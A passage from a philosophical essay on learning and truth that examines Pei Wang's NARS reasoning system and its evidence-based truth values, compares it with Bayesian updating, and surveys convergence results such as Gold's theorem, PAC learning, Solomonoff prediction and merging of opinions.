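Induction lets NARS form new sentences, whereas revision only updates the truth values of sentences it already has. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", the system derives "birds are black". When both premises are completely certain, the conclusion has the truth value (1, 0.5), the same as if the system had checked one bird and found it black.

To calculate the numbers, Wang first treats each statement as either true or false. If ravens are birds and are black, they count as one piece of positive evidence for "birds are black". If they are birds but not black, they count as one piece of negative evidence, and if they aren't birds, they don't count as evidence. He then extends this to values between 0 and 1 by multiplying them. Suppose the system holds "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The positive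 evidence for "birds are black" is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 of a piece, and the confidence is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45.

Abduction works in a similar way. From "ravens are black" and "the thing on the lawn is black", the system may guess that the thing on the lawn is a raven, again with a confidence of at most 0.5. Deduction can give conclusions with much higher confidence. If "ravens are birds" and "birds are animals" are both certain, then so is "ravens are animals".

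A guess with a confidence of 0.45 isn't worth much, but several guesses from separate evidence can add up. Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a paper he first presented in 1993, gives an example about flying. A user tells NARS that doves are birds and about 90 per cent of them fly, then the same about swans, and then that penguins are birds and none of them flies. Each statement has a confidence of 0.9. Wang used *k* = 2, but with *k* = 1 the belief "birds fly" develops like this:

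| Kinds of bird the system knows about | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doves | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Doves and swans | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Doves, swans and penguins | 0.60 | 0.71 |

NARS treats the belief as a statistical statement, not a claim about every bird, so the penguins don't refute it. They lower its frequency and raise its confidence.

This example shows what Wang means by a summary. Fewer than one in a hundred species of bird are flightless, so 0.60 is a poor estimate of the proportion of bird species that fly. But it is an accurate summary of what the user said, since one of the three kinds mentioned was the penguin. By Wang's standard the system has made no mistake so far, though it will revise the figure if it learns about sparrows and gulls.

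Experience alone doesn't determine the numbers, however. The revision rule follows from adding up evidence, but Wang had some choice about the other rules. He explains that several functions usually fit the yes-or-no cases, and that he prefers one that is simple and has a natural interpretation. For example, when two premises both have the truth value (0.90, 0.90), his 2001 deduction rule gives the conclusion (0.82, 0.80), while his 2004 rule gives (0.81, 0.66). On his list of publications, Wang describes the second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2025) as the up-to-date definition of the logic. Two versions of NARS could therefore summarise the same experience noticeably differently, and neither would be wrong by Wang's standard of agreement with the evidence unless that standard also determines which rule to use.

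### The green shirt

Wang's account of evidence also gives him an answer to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised in the 1940s. In the logic mathematicians use, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green shirt isn't black and isn't a raven, so it seems to support the second sentence. If the sentences are equivalent, it must also support the first, even though a shirt seems irrelevant to the colour of ravens.

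Wang thinks the trouble comes from a logic in which every general statement is about everything there is, and only counterexamples affect whether it is true. In NARS, the evidence about "ravens are black" comes from ravens, and the evidence about "things that aren't black aren't ravens" comes from things that aren't black. A white raven counts against both statements, but a black raven supports only the first and a green shirt only the second. If the system knows of nine black ravens, one white raven and 99 green shirts, the first statement has a frequency of 0.90 (9 of 10 ravens) and the second has a frequency of 0.99 (99 of 100 things that aren't black).

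The paradox can't arise if the two sentences have different truth values. But then NARS can't simply exchange one sentence for the other, which is often a useful inference. Wang's solution is neat, but the paradox can also be resolved by keeping the equivalence and accepting that the shirt is evidence, though far too weak to notice because there are so many more non-black things than ravens.

### What comes to mind

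NARS starts with an empty memory and organises its beliefs by concept. The concept "raven" holds the beliefs that mention ravens, and two beliefs can combine only if they share a term. "Ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" share the term "raven", so they can combine to produce the guess that birds are black.

Even a modest memory contains more possible combinations than NARS has time to try, so the system gives every concept, task and belief a priority and works more often on those with high priority. It raises the priority of beliefs that have proved useful or are relevant to the current situation. *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that the system removes beliefs with low priority. When time runs out, NARS gives the most confident answer it has found, which may depend on only a small part of what it knows.

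Priorities also affect what words mean to the system. For Wang, a term's meaning consists of its experienced relations with other terms. "Bird" means nothing to NARS until it appears in a sentence. If that sentence is "birds are animals", that is all "bird" means at first, and its meaning becomes richer as the system receives sentences about ravens, feathers and eggs. But the system never uses all of a term's meaning at once. After many questions about poetry, it might connect "raven" mainly with Edgar Allan Poe, and after many questions about zoos, with feeding times.

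The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad criticised theories of this kind by arguing that someone who knew no Chinese could never learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition would lead to more unknown words. Wang replies that NARS doesn't have this problem. Its designers build in the meaning of "is a kind of", and its other terms get their relations from the system's interactions with an environment, so those relations aren't arbitrary. He says that a computer that experiences only sentences still has genuine experience, although it is much coarser than ours.

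The reply is fair but incomplete. The environment of the 2004 version was a person or another computer that sent it sentences, so all its evidence about ravens came from someone who had already sorted the world into ravens and other things. NARS was therefore partly summarising its user's summary. The 2021 version described in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* can also connect to sensors and motors, which would let it collect some evidence for itself.

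### Truth without a model

Most logicians define truth using a model, a description of the relevant part of the world in another language. They link each word of the formal language to an object or relation in the model, and a sentence is true if it corresponds to a fact in the model. Wang first tried this approach for NARS, then gave it up. The model has to be complete, consistent and unchanging, and the system has no access to it. He says that if we supply one, we learn only what the words mean to us, not what they mean to the system.

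If a true sentence were one that no later evidence can threaten, NARS could also never know that any of its sentences is true, because it is always open to new evidence. Induction would be invalid too, because it sometimes leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Wang instead defines truth by evidence, so an inference is valid if the truth value of its conclusion correctly reports the support the premises give it. "Birds are black (1, 0.5)" is a valid conclusion because the system has one piece of evidence for it and none against.

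This makes truth value and degree of belief the same thing. Wang considers the objection that someone could trick the system into strongly believing something false. For example, a zookeeper might show NARS 99 black ravens and hide a cage of white ones. The system would then believe "ravens are black" with a truth value of (1, 0.99). Wang answers that the belief is false only from the keeper's point of view, because the keeper knows what the system has not yet experienced.

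But if the keeper never opens the cage, nothing the system experiences will count against its belief, even though the keeper knows the belief is wrong. Wang could reply that the keeper has seen the white ravens, so "false" means that the belief conflicts with the keeper's evidence. This works as long as somebody has seen them. If nobody had, the ravens would still be white, but we could not say so if we defined truth by evidence. Wang accepts that the natural world exists independently of us and is the source of all our knowledge, so it is hard to see why he would object to saying that unseen ravens can be white.

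Pei Wang has a good reason for not defining truth in NARS as agreement with the world. The program can't use a standard it has no access to, and it needs some way to tell strong beliefs from weak ones. But this is a reason for designing the program that way, and we can still ask whether the ravens are in fact black.

### No function to approximate

Most machine learning starts from a different assumption. Someone who trains a program to recognise ravens in photographs assumes that a function, or fixed rule, assigns the right label to each photograph. The training examples are samples of this function, and the program has to work out the rest by assuming that similar photographs get similar labels. Wang and Li call this function approximation. It presupposes a right answer, because the program has learned perfectly when its function matches the one the examples came from.

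Wang and Li call what NARS does self-organisation. The system has no separate training phase. Everything it does, including answering a question, changes its memory a little. Reasoning and learning are therefore the same process, called reasoning when described by its single steps and learning when described by its lasting effects. Wang and Li argue that this kind of learning is more general and flexible, but admit that it is less predictable.

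They also say that NARS naturally learns from single examples, keeps learning while it works, and carries what it has learned from one task to another. Wang points out that researchers have had to make a special effort to add each of these abilities to conventional systems. But NARS can have these abilities by design without being good at them. For example, it can learn from a single black bird that birds are black, even though most aren't.

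The two kinds of learning are also more alike than their names make them sound. When NARS has seen ten ravens, nine of them black, and uses them to form an expectation about the eleventh, it generalises from known cases to an unknown one, as the photograph program does. The main difference is that we can test the photograph program on new pictures whose labels we know, and Wang rejects that kind of standard for NARS.

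Wang's publications include practical projects with Cisco, on detecting anomalies in "smart cities" (2020), and with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on warning drivers of collisions (2022). Both combined NARS with other techniques, so even a good result for the whole system would be weak evidence that NARS itself learns well. A more informative experiment would give NARS and a conventional learner the same changing stream of inputs and the same limits on time and memory, then measure which achieved its goals more often.

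### A Bayesian with the same two numbers

Statisticians could track both the proportion and the amount of evidence long before NARS. A Bayesian, who represents beliefs as probabilities and updates them using Bayes' theorem, might assume that each raven has some fixed but unknown chance of being black. She can describe her uncertainty about that chance with a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. She might start both at ½, then add one to *a* for each black raven and one to *b* for each raven of another colour.

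After nine black ravens in ten, *a* is 9.5 and *b* is 1.5. The probability that the next raven is black is *a* / (*a* + *b*), or 9.5/11, which is 0.86. This is exactly the expectation that NARS calculates. After the five extra ravens, she gets 11.5/16, or 0.72, and so does NARS. The match is no accident, because we can rewrite Wang's formula as

*e* = *c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × ½.

In Bayesian terms, the confidence is the weight she gives to the observed frequency, and the rest of the weight goes to her starting guess of one half.

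Wang acknowledges the resemblance. He also notes that Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, which uses upper and lower betting rates instead of single probabilities, gives the same interval for the near future as NARS. If a count of cases carries all the same information, it isn't obvious why anyone needs a new logic.

Wang (2004), in *The limitation of Bayesianism*, replies that a system that has to revise its beliefs needs more than a single probability for each one, and that people overlook this because they confuse two kinds of condition. His 1993 paper sets out the argument at length. Every probability depends on background knowledge, which he calls its implicit condition. A Bayesian system learns by finding out that a statement it already has a probability for is true, then adjusting its other probabilities. That statement, called an explicit condition, must be definitely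 true or false, belong to the system's stock of statements, and have had a probability above zero.

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.90 to a raven's being black, and a source with different background knowledge assigns 0.40. Bayes' theorem doesn't apply directly to the new probability, because it isn't a statement that the system can find to be true. A generalisation called Jeffrey's rule accepts a new probability, but it replaces the 0.90 with 0.40 and ignores the earlier evidence. Wang calls this updating and distinguishes it from revision, which takes account of both.

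The right result depends on the observations behind the two probabilities, so it can't be worked out from 0.90 and 0.40 alone. If they come from ten ravens and five others, the result is about 0.73. If the five ravens were among the ten, it is still 0.90. If they come from ten ravens and a thousand others, it is about 0.40.

Wang is right about this, but his argument applies to a Bayesian who stores only one number for each belief. The Bayesian with *a* and *b* can tell all three cases apart if she knows where the reports come from, which NARS also has to know. In 1993 Wang discussed a suggestion by Peter Cheeseman, a defender of probability in AI, that the standard deviation could show how likely a belief is to change. Wang objected that if *n* tests all have the same result, the standard deviation is zero whether *n* is large or small. That is true of the standard deviation of the test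 results, but the standard deviation of the beta distribution falls from 0.25 after one black raven to about 0.007 after a hundred.

Wang has a better case on two other points. First, a probability distribution covers a fixed set of statements. If none of them mentions penguins, the system can't learn about penguins by applying Bayes' theorem, and somebody has to give it a new distribution. NARS creates a concept when it first encounters the word. Second, NARS evaluates each belief on its own evidence and doesn't try to keep all its beliefs consistent. This saves a lot of computation, but its beliefs about ravens, birds and black things may be inconsistent. Wang chose his formula for expectations partly so that nobody could exploit the system by betting with it on a statement and its negation, but the formula doesn't protect it against more complicated combinations of bets.

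His other main objection is that the Bayesian assumes the raven's chance of being black is fixed. NARS doesn't assume this, or even that the frequency will ever approach a limit. Yet its revision rule gives old and new ravens equal weight, which is just what one would do if the chance were fixed. Dropping the assumption changes what the numbers mean without changing the numbers. (The 2021 version attaches times to statements about events, so it has some means of treating old evidence differently.)

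### Whether the numbers settle

Wang and Li claim that NARS never settles into a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, but whether that holds depends a good deal on the inputs. Suppose the proportion of ravens that are black stays at four in five. As NARS receives evidence about more ravens, the frequency of "ravens are black" will approach 0.80 and the confidence will approach 1. After 10,000 ravens, one more can't change the frequency by more than 0.0001.

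In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang defines complete truth as the truth value (1, 1). He says that a system like NARS can't reach it, but that its knowledge can approach it "infinitely". If every raven the system observes is black, its belief that ravens are black has the truth value (1, 0.99) after 99 ravens and (1, 0.9999) after 9,999, by which point the belief has, for practical purposes, stopped changing.

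Beliefs can stop changing even under the assumption of insufficient knowledge, which implies only that any belief might change. For beliefs to keep changing, something has to keep disturbing them, such as a changing environment, shifting concepts or forgetting.

Wang says that we can't assume a frequency always has a limit, and a changing environment can keep it from having one. Suppose the system meets one black raven, then two white ones, four black, eight white, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The frequency of "ravens are black" is 0.68 after 31 ravens, 0.33 after 63 and 0.67 after 127, and it will keep swinging like this forever.

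In this example, confidence rises from 0.97 to 0.98 and then 0.99 while the frequency keeps halving and doubling. This is consistent with Wang's definition, because confidence measures only how far the next raven can move the frequency, and each raven moves it less than the one before. But it makes confidence a poor guide to how long a belief will last when the surroundings change slowly. The pattern is perfectly regular, so a learner whose hypothesis class included it might settle on it quite early.

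Shifting concepts are a less certain cause. A fixed vocabulary of 100 terms allows only 10,000 sentences of the form "S is a kind of P". If the stream of evidence is stationary and the system forgets nothing, the truth value of each sentence that keeps getting evidence will settle, and so will the meanings of the terms. The part of a meaning that the system uses on a given occasion will still vary, mainly because it depends on recent questions and people keep asking about different things.

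The vocabulary of NARS isn't fixed, though. The system can build any number of compound terms, such as "black bird that isn't a raven". In a rich enough environment, it might go on finding useful new concepts even if nothing around it changed. This is probably the best support for Wang's claim, but it requires a world that contains more than the learner can ever take in, and a few thousand ravens are too few for that.

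Forgetting can keep a belief from settling even in a simple and unchanging world. NARS stores two numbers for each belief, whether the belief rests on ten ravens or ten thousand. When its memory is full, it therefore drops whole beliefs that haven't been useful, rather than individual observations. If it drops "ravens are black" and then receives new information about ravens, it has to start from very little evidence, and this could happen repeatedly.

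The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler learner that remembers only the last 50 ravens. Suppose each raven has an 80 per cent chance of being black, whatever colour the others were. The frequency of black ravens in its memory will typically be about 0.06 above or below 0.80, and this error won't shrink as it sees more ravens. If it remembers 5,000 ravens, the typical error falls to about 0.006. The learner with the small memory never converges on 0.80, but the true chance is still fixed at 0.80, and a larger memory brings the learner closer to it.

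## When is a learner sure to reach the correct description?

The raven counter with the larger memory gets closer to 0.80 because each raven in the example has a fixed chance of being black, and a running proportion is a good estimate of a fixed chance. Every convergence theorem assumes some match of this kind between the learner and the world. This is usually realizability, the assumption that the process producing the data is in the learner's hypothesis class. With that assumption, realists can prove that some learners reach the correct description, or at least correct predictions. How much they can prove depends on the data the learner gets and on what counts as success.

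### Guessing a set of numbers

E. Mark Gold proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He wanted a formal model of how children learn to speak. A language in his model is a set of sentences, but the proof also works for sets of numbers.

A teacher picks a set of numbers from a list of sets that the learner knows, and reads out its members one at a time. The teacher may use any order and repeat numbers, but must read every member at least once. After each number, the learner guesses a set. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) defines success as eventually settling on the correct guess and never changing it again. Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner must succeed for every set on the list and every order of reading, but it doesn't have to know when it has settled on the correct guess. It can therefore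 reach a final answer while remaining open to correction, as Popper wanted.

If the list contains every finite set of numbers and nothing else, the learner can succeed by simply guessing the set of numbers it has heard so far. When the set is {3, 8, 20}, the guess becomes right as soon as all three have come up, and it stays right because the teacher has no new numbers to read.

Gold proved that no method always succeeds once the list also includes the set of all the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The easy method fails because it only ever guesses finite sets. If another learner succeeds on all the finite sets, the teacher can read "1" again and again until the learner guesses {1}. It must do so eventually, since {1} would be the right answer if the teacher never read anything else. The teacher then reads "2", repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, moves on to 3, and so on. Every number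 is eventually read, so the right answer is the infinite set, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that settles on "all the numbers" sooner, say after hearing the numbers from 1 to 10, fails on a finite set, because the teacher can go on repeating those ten for ever.

The learner can fail even if the list leaves out most of the finite sets. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) uses only {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all numbers. Without the infinite set, the learner could guess the set that ends at the largest number it had heard. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which lists a learner can handle, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) uses her criterion in its account of the problem. Each set on the list must have a finite sample of members that no smaller set on the list fully contains. The number 7 is such a sample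 for {1, …, 7}, because every smaller set in the chain lacks it. The set of all numbers has no such sample, because every finite sample from it fits inside one of the finite sets.

The difficulty disappears if the teacher also names numbers that are not in the set. The learner can then guess "all the numbers" until it hears of one that is missing, and after that guess only the members it has heard so far. A weaker standard of success would also help. A learner allowed two guesses at a time could always give "all the numbers" and "the numbers heard so far", and one of them would eventually be correct and stay correct. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies such relaxed standards.

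Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as evidence that children are born knowing something about grammar, since otherwise they could not learn it from correct sentences alone. Critics replied that the theorem doesn't apply to children, because they have biases and limited memories, but Johnson points out that it covers every possible learner, biased or not. He objects instead that Gold's standard of success differs from the one children meet. Gold requires learners to succeed however perversely the teacher behaves, but sets no deadline. Children need to succeed only in normal surroundings, and they do so within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate. Neither kind of success implies the other. The theorem shows that a learner with a rich enough list of possible descriptions cannot be guaranteed to succeed on every possible stream of experience, which leaves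 open whether ordinary learners reach the truth.

Even when the list of possible languages is tiny, there may be no fixed point by which a learner is sure to have reached the correct one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a list of two languages, one containing all strings of letters and the other only strings of even length. A learner can identify either in the limit by guessing the even-length language until a string of odd length appears, then switching to the other. But no number of even-length strings guarantees that the next one will also have even length.

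### Probably approximately correct

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) relaxed Gold's demands by allowing the learner to end with a slightly wrong description and occasionally to fail altogether. He also required the learner to finish in a number of steps that a real machine could carry out, and to keep its chance of failing below a limit fixed in advance. Researchers now call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The examples come at random, with probabilities that the learner doesn't know, and the learner's errors count in proportion to how often they would arise under the same probabilities.

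Suppose the commuter wants a rule for when her bus will be late. She writes down 20 conditions that may hold on a given morning, such as rain, roadworks or school holidays. She assumes that some of them cause delays, and that the bus is late exactly when at least one of these holds. Each condition either causes delays or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rules. Every morning she notes which conditions hold and whether the bus is late, and she crosses out the rules that don't match what happened.

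A rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of mornings has less than a 95 per cent chance of surviving one morning, and less than a 0.95^*m* chance of surviving *m* independent mornings. There are at most 2²⁰ rules as bad as that, so the chance that any of them survives is less than 2²⁰ × 0.95^*m*. After 370 mornings this comes to about 0.006. The usual formula for the number of examples needed is slightly more cautious:

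*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

Here |*H*| is the number of hypotheses, *ε* is the error she will tolerate, and *δ* is the chance of failure she will accept. For 2²⁰ rules, 5 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05, or about 370 mornings. She can then trust any rule that has survived. The number of mornings grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the rules would add only about 14 mornings.

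She still may not have the true rule. Suppose a rail strike also makes the bus late, and strikes fall on one morning in a thousand. There is a 69 per cent chance that she will see no strike in 370 mornings. If she sees none, the true rule and an otherwise identical rule that leaves out strikes will fit her notebook equally well. By the formula, she would need about 18,500 mornings, or over 70 years of going to work, to rule out every rule that errs on more than one morning in a thousand. With unlimited time she would find the true rule, provided that each wrong rule sometimes gives a wrong answer. But the guarantee for a fixed number of mornings only limits her rate of error.

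Some people read the theorem as a defence of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple theories. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter, explains that under suitable conditions any algorithm that always finds a short description consistent with the data is a PAC learner. This works because there are few short descriptions: only about two million strings of bits are 20 bits long or shorter. But the formula depends only on how many hypotheses there are, so a million long rules that the commuter picked in advance would have the same guarantee as a million short ones. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) considers whether results like these can justify a preference for simplicity. Such results give the commuter a reason to start with a small class, but no reason to expect the true rule to be in it.

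A learner may also have enough examples but no feasible way to use them. Valiant argued this from cryptography. If a cipher has a 128-bit secret key and the task is to predict one bit of each encrypted message, there are 2¹²⁸ hypotheses, one for each key. By the formula, fewer than 1,900 examples are enough. But anyone who could find, in a reasonable time, a key that fits those examples would have broken the cipher. So if good ciphers exist, the hypothesis class can contain a correct description, and the data can be enough to pick out a good approximation to it, even though no feasible procedure finds one.

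### Betting on every program

The commuter's guarantee depends on her list of 20 conditions, and using a much longer list is one way to avoid leaving something out. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, a late summary of work he had begun by 1960, uses every computer program as the list. If coin tosses produce a random string of bits, and a computer that can carry out any program runs it, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1 in 1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million. The probability of a sequence is the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with it. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the total for programs that continue the sequence with a 1 to the total for those that continue it with a 0.

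Now suppose that the data come from some process that a program can describe, possibly one that involves chance. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence of predictions, is less than roughly

(ln 2 / 2) × *K*,

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 347.

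The proof uses the weight that the learner gives the true process at the start, which is about 2^−*K*. Because of this weight, the learner gives every sequence at least 2^−*K* times the probability that the true process gives it. If we divide the true process's probability by the learner's, the logarithm of the result is therefore at most *K* ln 2. That logarithm is a sum of contributions from the separate steps, and the expected contribution of each step is at least twice the squared error at that step. The expected total of the squared errors is therefore at most half of *K* ln 2.

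*Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the same formula, and Hutter later extended the argument to any weighted list of processes that includes the true one. The limit then depends on the logarithm of one over the true process's starting weight. For 2²⁰ equally weighted processes, the limit is only 6.9.

A total of 347 is small for a sequence that never ends. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the learner can expect to be that far off at most about 34,700 times. But the learner can't work out from the theorem when those errors will come. Solomonoff discusses a system that has answered so many algebra questions that its errors are small. When it starts getting questions about linguistics, its errors will jump. This is consistent with the theorem, because a process that answers both kinds of question has a longer description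 than one that answers only algebra questions, so *K* was larger than it seemed from the algebra questions alone. The same would be true if a bus company changed its routes after ten years without a change. Such cases make the theorem less useful to someone who wants to know how long good predictions will last.

The value of *K* also depends on the choice of computer. A machine with built-in instructions for buses would need a shorter program for the commuter's town. Solomonoff welcomes this as a way to supply background knowledge, though it means that the limit depends on both the process and the machine.

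The theorem limits the error of the predictions but doesn't identify the program that produced the data. Adding useless instructions to a program changes its length but not its output, so any sequence that one program produces is also produced by infinitely many others. Some rival programs also describe different worlds, like the commuter's theories with and without the coffee stop. If two such programs give the same probabilities to everything the learner will ever observe, the shorter one keeps the greater weight whether or not it is true. Solomonoff adds that it is impossible to know whether a given hypothesis has the greatest weight. No computer can calculate his predictions exactly, and Putnam had already shown by a diagonal argument that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

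### When Bayesians agree

Two Bayesians who build their starting probabilities on different machines will disagree at first. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 when such disagreements disappear. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, presents their theorem. Call the two opinions *P* and *Q*, and suppose that *Q* gives probability zero to every event that *P* does. Then the person who holds *Q* can be certain that, as they both watch the same data, they will come to agree about the whole future, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. If *P* also gives probability zero to every event that *Q* does, both of them can be certain of this.

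Two learners can disagree widely at first about what is likely and still come to agree, as long as they agree about what has no chance. Suppose one birdwatcher describes her uncertainty about the proportion of ravens that are black with a beta distribution that starts at *a* = *b* = ½, and another starts at *a* = 20 and *b* = 1. The first gives the next raven a 50 per cent chance of being black, and the second gives it 95 per cent. After each has seen 1,000 ravens, 800 of them black, both put the chance at about 80 per cent.

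A third birdwatcher is certain from the outset that the chance is exactly 0.8. If she is right, she and the first birdwatcher will agree more and more closely about the next raven. But she gives probability one to the claim that the proportion will eventually settle on exactly 0.8, while the first gives it probability zero, because a smooth curve puts no weight on any single value. No number of ravens will change either probability.

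If *Q* is the process that actually produces the data, the theorem implies that a learner who rules out nothing that can really happen will end up with the right probabilities for the future. This condition again concerns the match between the learner and the world, and she can't check it by looking at her own opinions. Without it, the theorem implies only that each person is confident the other will come to agree with them.

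### A coin that isn't on the list

A simple example shows what can happen when realizability fails. A Bayesian believes that a coin lands heads either 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the time, and she starts with even odds. Each head multiplies her odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. If heads are ahead of tails by *d*, her odds are therefore

(7/3)^*d*.

Now suppose the coin is fair. After 100 tosses, one side is typically ahead by about 10. This gives odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so she will be more than 99.9 per cent sure of one of her two descriptions. After 10,000 tosses the typical lead is about 100, and the odds are more than 10³⁶ to 1. But with a fair coin, the lead is certain to return to zero again and again, and to become large in the other direction. She therefore spends most of her time almost certain of one description or the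 other, although both are false, and never stops switching between them.

If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, she does settle on 0.7. After 100 tosses there will be about 20 more heads than tails, which makes her odds on 0.7 about 23 million to one, and the odds keep growing. She becomes certain and goes on expecting 70 per cent heads for ever, so her squared error approaches 0.01 per toss. If one of her two descriptions had been true, her expected total squared error over all future tosses would have been at most 0.35, by the same formula that gave 347. With the 0.6 coin, her total passes 0.35 after a few dozen tosses and grows without limit.

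A second Bayesian allows the same two coins but starts with odds of nine to one in favour of the 0.7 coin. The two Bayesians rule out exactly the same events, so both can be certain that they will come to agree. With the 0.6 coin they do agree, but both are wrong. They don't come to agree with the fair coin, because heads and tails draw level infinitely often, and each time the first expects 50 per cent heads and the second expects 66 per cent. Agreement between learners who share a hypothesis class is therefore weaker evidence of truth than Peirce hoped.

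Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian whose model is wrong ends up confining her belief to a limited set of hypotheses. The set may contain more than one, and her belief may never settle into a fixed division among them, as happens with the fair coin. If the model is correct, the set contains only the true hypothesis. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which belief narrows to a single hypothesis even though the model may be wrong, as it does with the 0.6 coin. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended such results to much richer models, showing that belief collects around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how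 much less probability, on average and on a logarithmic scale, a hypothesis gives to the data than the true process does. For the 0.6 coin, the divergence is 0.023 for the hypothesis 0.7 and 0.192 for 0.3. For the fair coin, both hypotheses have the same divergence.

The closest hypothesis in this sense may not be the closest in any sense that matters to the learner. Imagine a coin that lands heads once in 20 tosses on average, and a Bayesian who considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.0001 and 0.3. Each head multiplies her odds on 0.3 by 3,000, and each tail multiplies them by about 0.7, so one head and 19 tails multiply them by about 3.4. Over many tosses she becomes certain of 0.3 and expects six times as many heads as the coin produces, although 0.0001 is nearer to the true chance of 0.05.

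PAC learning has a similar fallback. *occams razor and pac learning* (2014) explains that without realizability, the learner can be sure only of coming close to the best hypothesis available. If none of the commuter's million rules is right, she can still find one whose error is within 5 percentage points of the lowest error among them. By a standard calculation, though, this guarantee takes about 15,300 mornings instead of 370, and even the best rule may be poor.

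Realists can reply that the Bayesian with two coins should have allowed for more possibilities. Even if she had given 0.6 a starting probability of only one in a million, her expected total error would have been at most 6.9. She could also have noticed that something was wrong. If the chance of heads were 0.7, she would expect about 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, give or take 15, but she got about 600. She could not have discovered this by updating her odds, because updating only compares the hypotheses on her list with one another. She has to test the whole list against the data, then think of something to add. Wang would probably consider this normal for a learner, since NARS does not assume that its current concepts cover what comes next.

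### Naming a rule and following it

Solomonoff's theorem suggests that predicting well is easier than finding the true description. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make a similar comparison within Gold's game. The teacher reads out members of a set as before, but every set on the list is now infinite. The learner has to produce a member that the teacher hasn't read out yet, instead of naming the set. It succeeds if everything it produces from some point on is correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite sets, including some lists for which identification is impossible.

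One of their lists contains every sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that either goes up for ever from a starting point or runs for ever in both directions. No learner can always identify the right sequence, because the teacher can reveal smaller numbers whenever the learner settles on a starting point. But the learner can produce new members without knowing whether the sequence has a beginning. If it has heard 7, 19 and 31, it can add the gap of 12 to 31 and answer 43. This must be right because the gap between any two members is a multiple of the spacing.

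This gives some support to the view that learning produces only what the learner needs to act, but the success is limited. If the true spacing is 4, a learner that keeps adding 12 will never mention 35 or 39. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm may likewise draw on a smaller and smaller part of the true set. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports a later finding that the strongest requirement, generation "with breadth", is as hard as identification. Some practical goals therefore require the learner to get the description right.

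| Result | What has to be true of the learner and the world | What the learner is sure to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | The true set is on the list, and every set on the list has a sample that excludes its smaller rivals | The correct description, at an unknown time |
| PAC learning | The true rule is in the class, and the examples come from one unchanging source | Probably a rule with few errors, after a known number of examples |
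| Solomonoff prediction | Some program describes the process | Predictions with a finite expected total error |
| Merging of opinions | The learner rules out nothing that can really happen | The right probabilities for the future, at an unknown time |
| Generation in the limit | The true set is on the list, and every set on the list is infinite | Correct new examples, at an unknown time |

Only identification in the limit requires the learner to end up with the correct description. The other four results guarantee the kind of success that someone who regards knowledge as a summary of experience would also want. But all five proofs assume a true set, rule or process and define success by comparison with it, so a constructivist can't adopt them unchanged. Regret bounds don't need that assumption, because they compare a learner only with a set of rivals on whatever data arrive.

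## How can learning be judged without a correct description?

A learner can use experience to rank the summaries that experience hasn't ruled out, even if it can't compare them with the truth. Von Glasersfeld denied this, but two mathematical theories show that it is possible. Minimum description length ranks summaries by how much they shorten the record of what happened. Prediction with expert advice compares a learner's errors with those of its best rival. Neither theory requires assumptions about what produced the data.

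### Sending the notebook to a friend

Suppose the commuter has kept her notebook for 1,000 mornings, writing a 1 when the bus was on time and a 0 when it was late. There are 900 ones. She wants to send the whole record to a friend, in order, using as few binary digits, or bits, as she can. Copying it out takes 1,000 bits.

She can save space if she and her friend agree on a code that has short codewords for likely records and long ones for unlikely records. In the best such code, an outcome with probability *p* costs log₂(1/*p*) bits. If they treat every morning as having a 90 per cent chance of a punctual bus, each 1 costs 0.152 bits and each 0 costs 3.32. (Fractions of a bit make sense because one codeword covers the whole record.) The total is

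900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 = 469 bits.

Encoding the record would take 522 bits with the summary "on time 80 per cent of the time", 677 with "99 per cent", and the full 1,000 with "half the time". We can rank the summaries by these totals without knowing the bus's real chance of being on time, or whether it has one.

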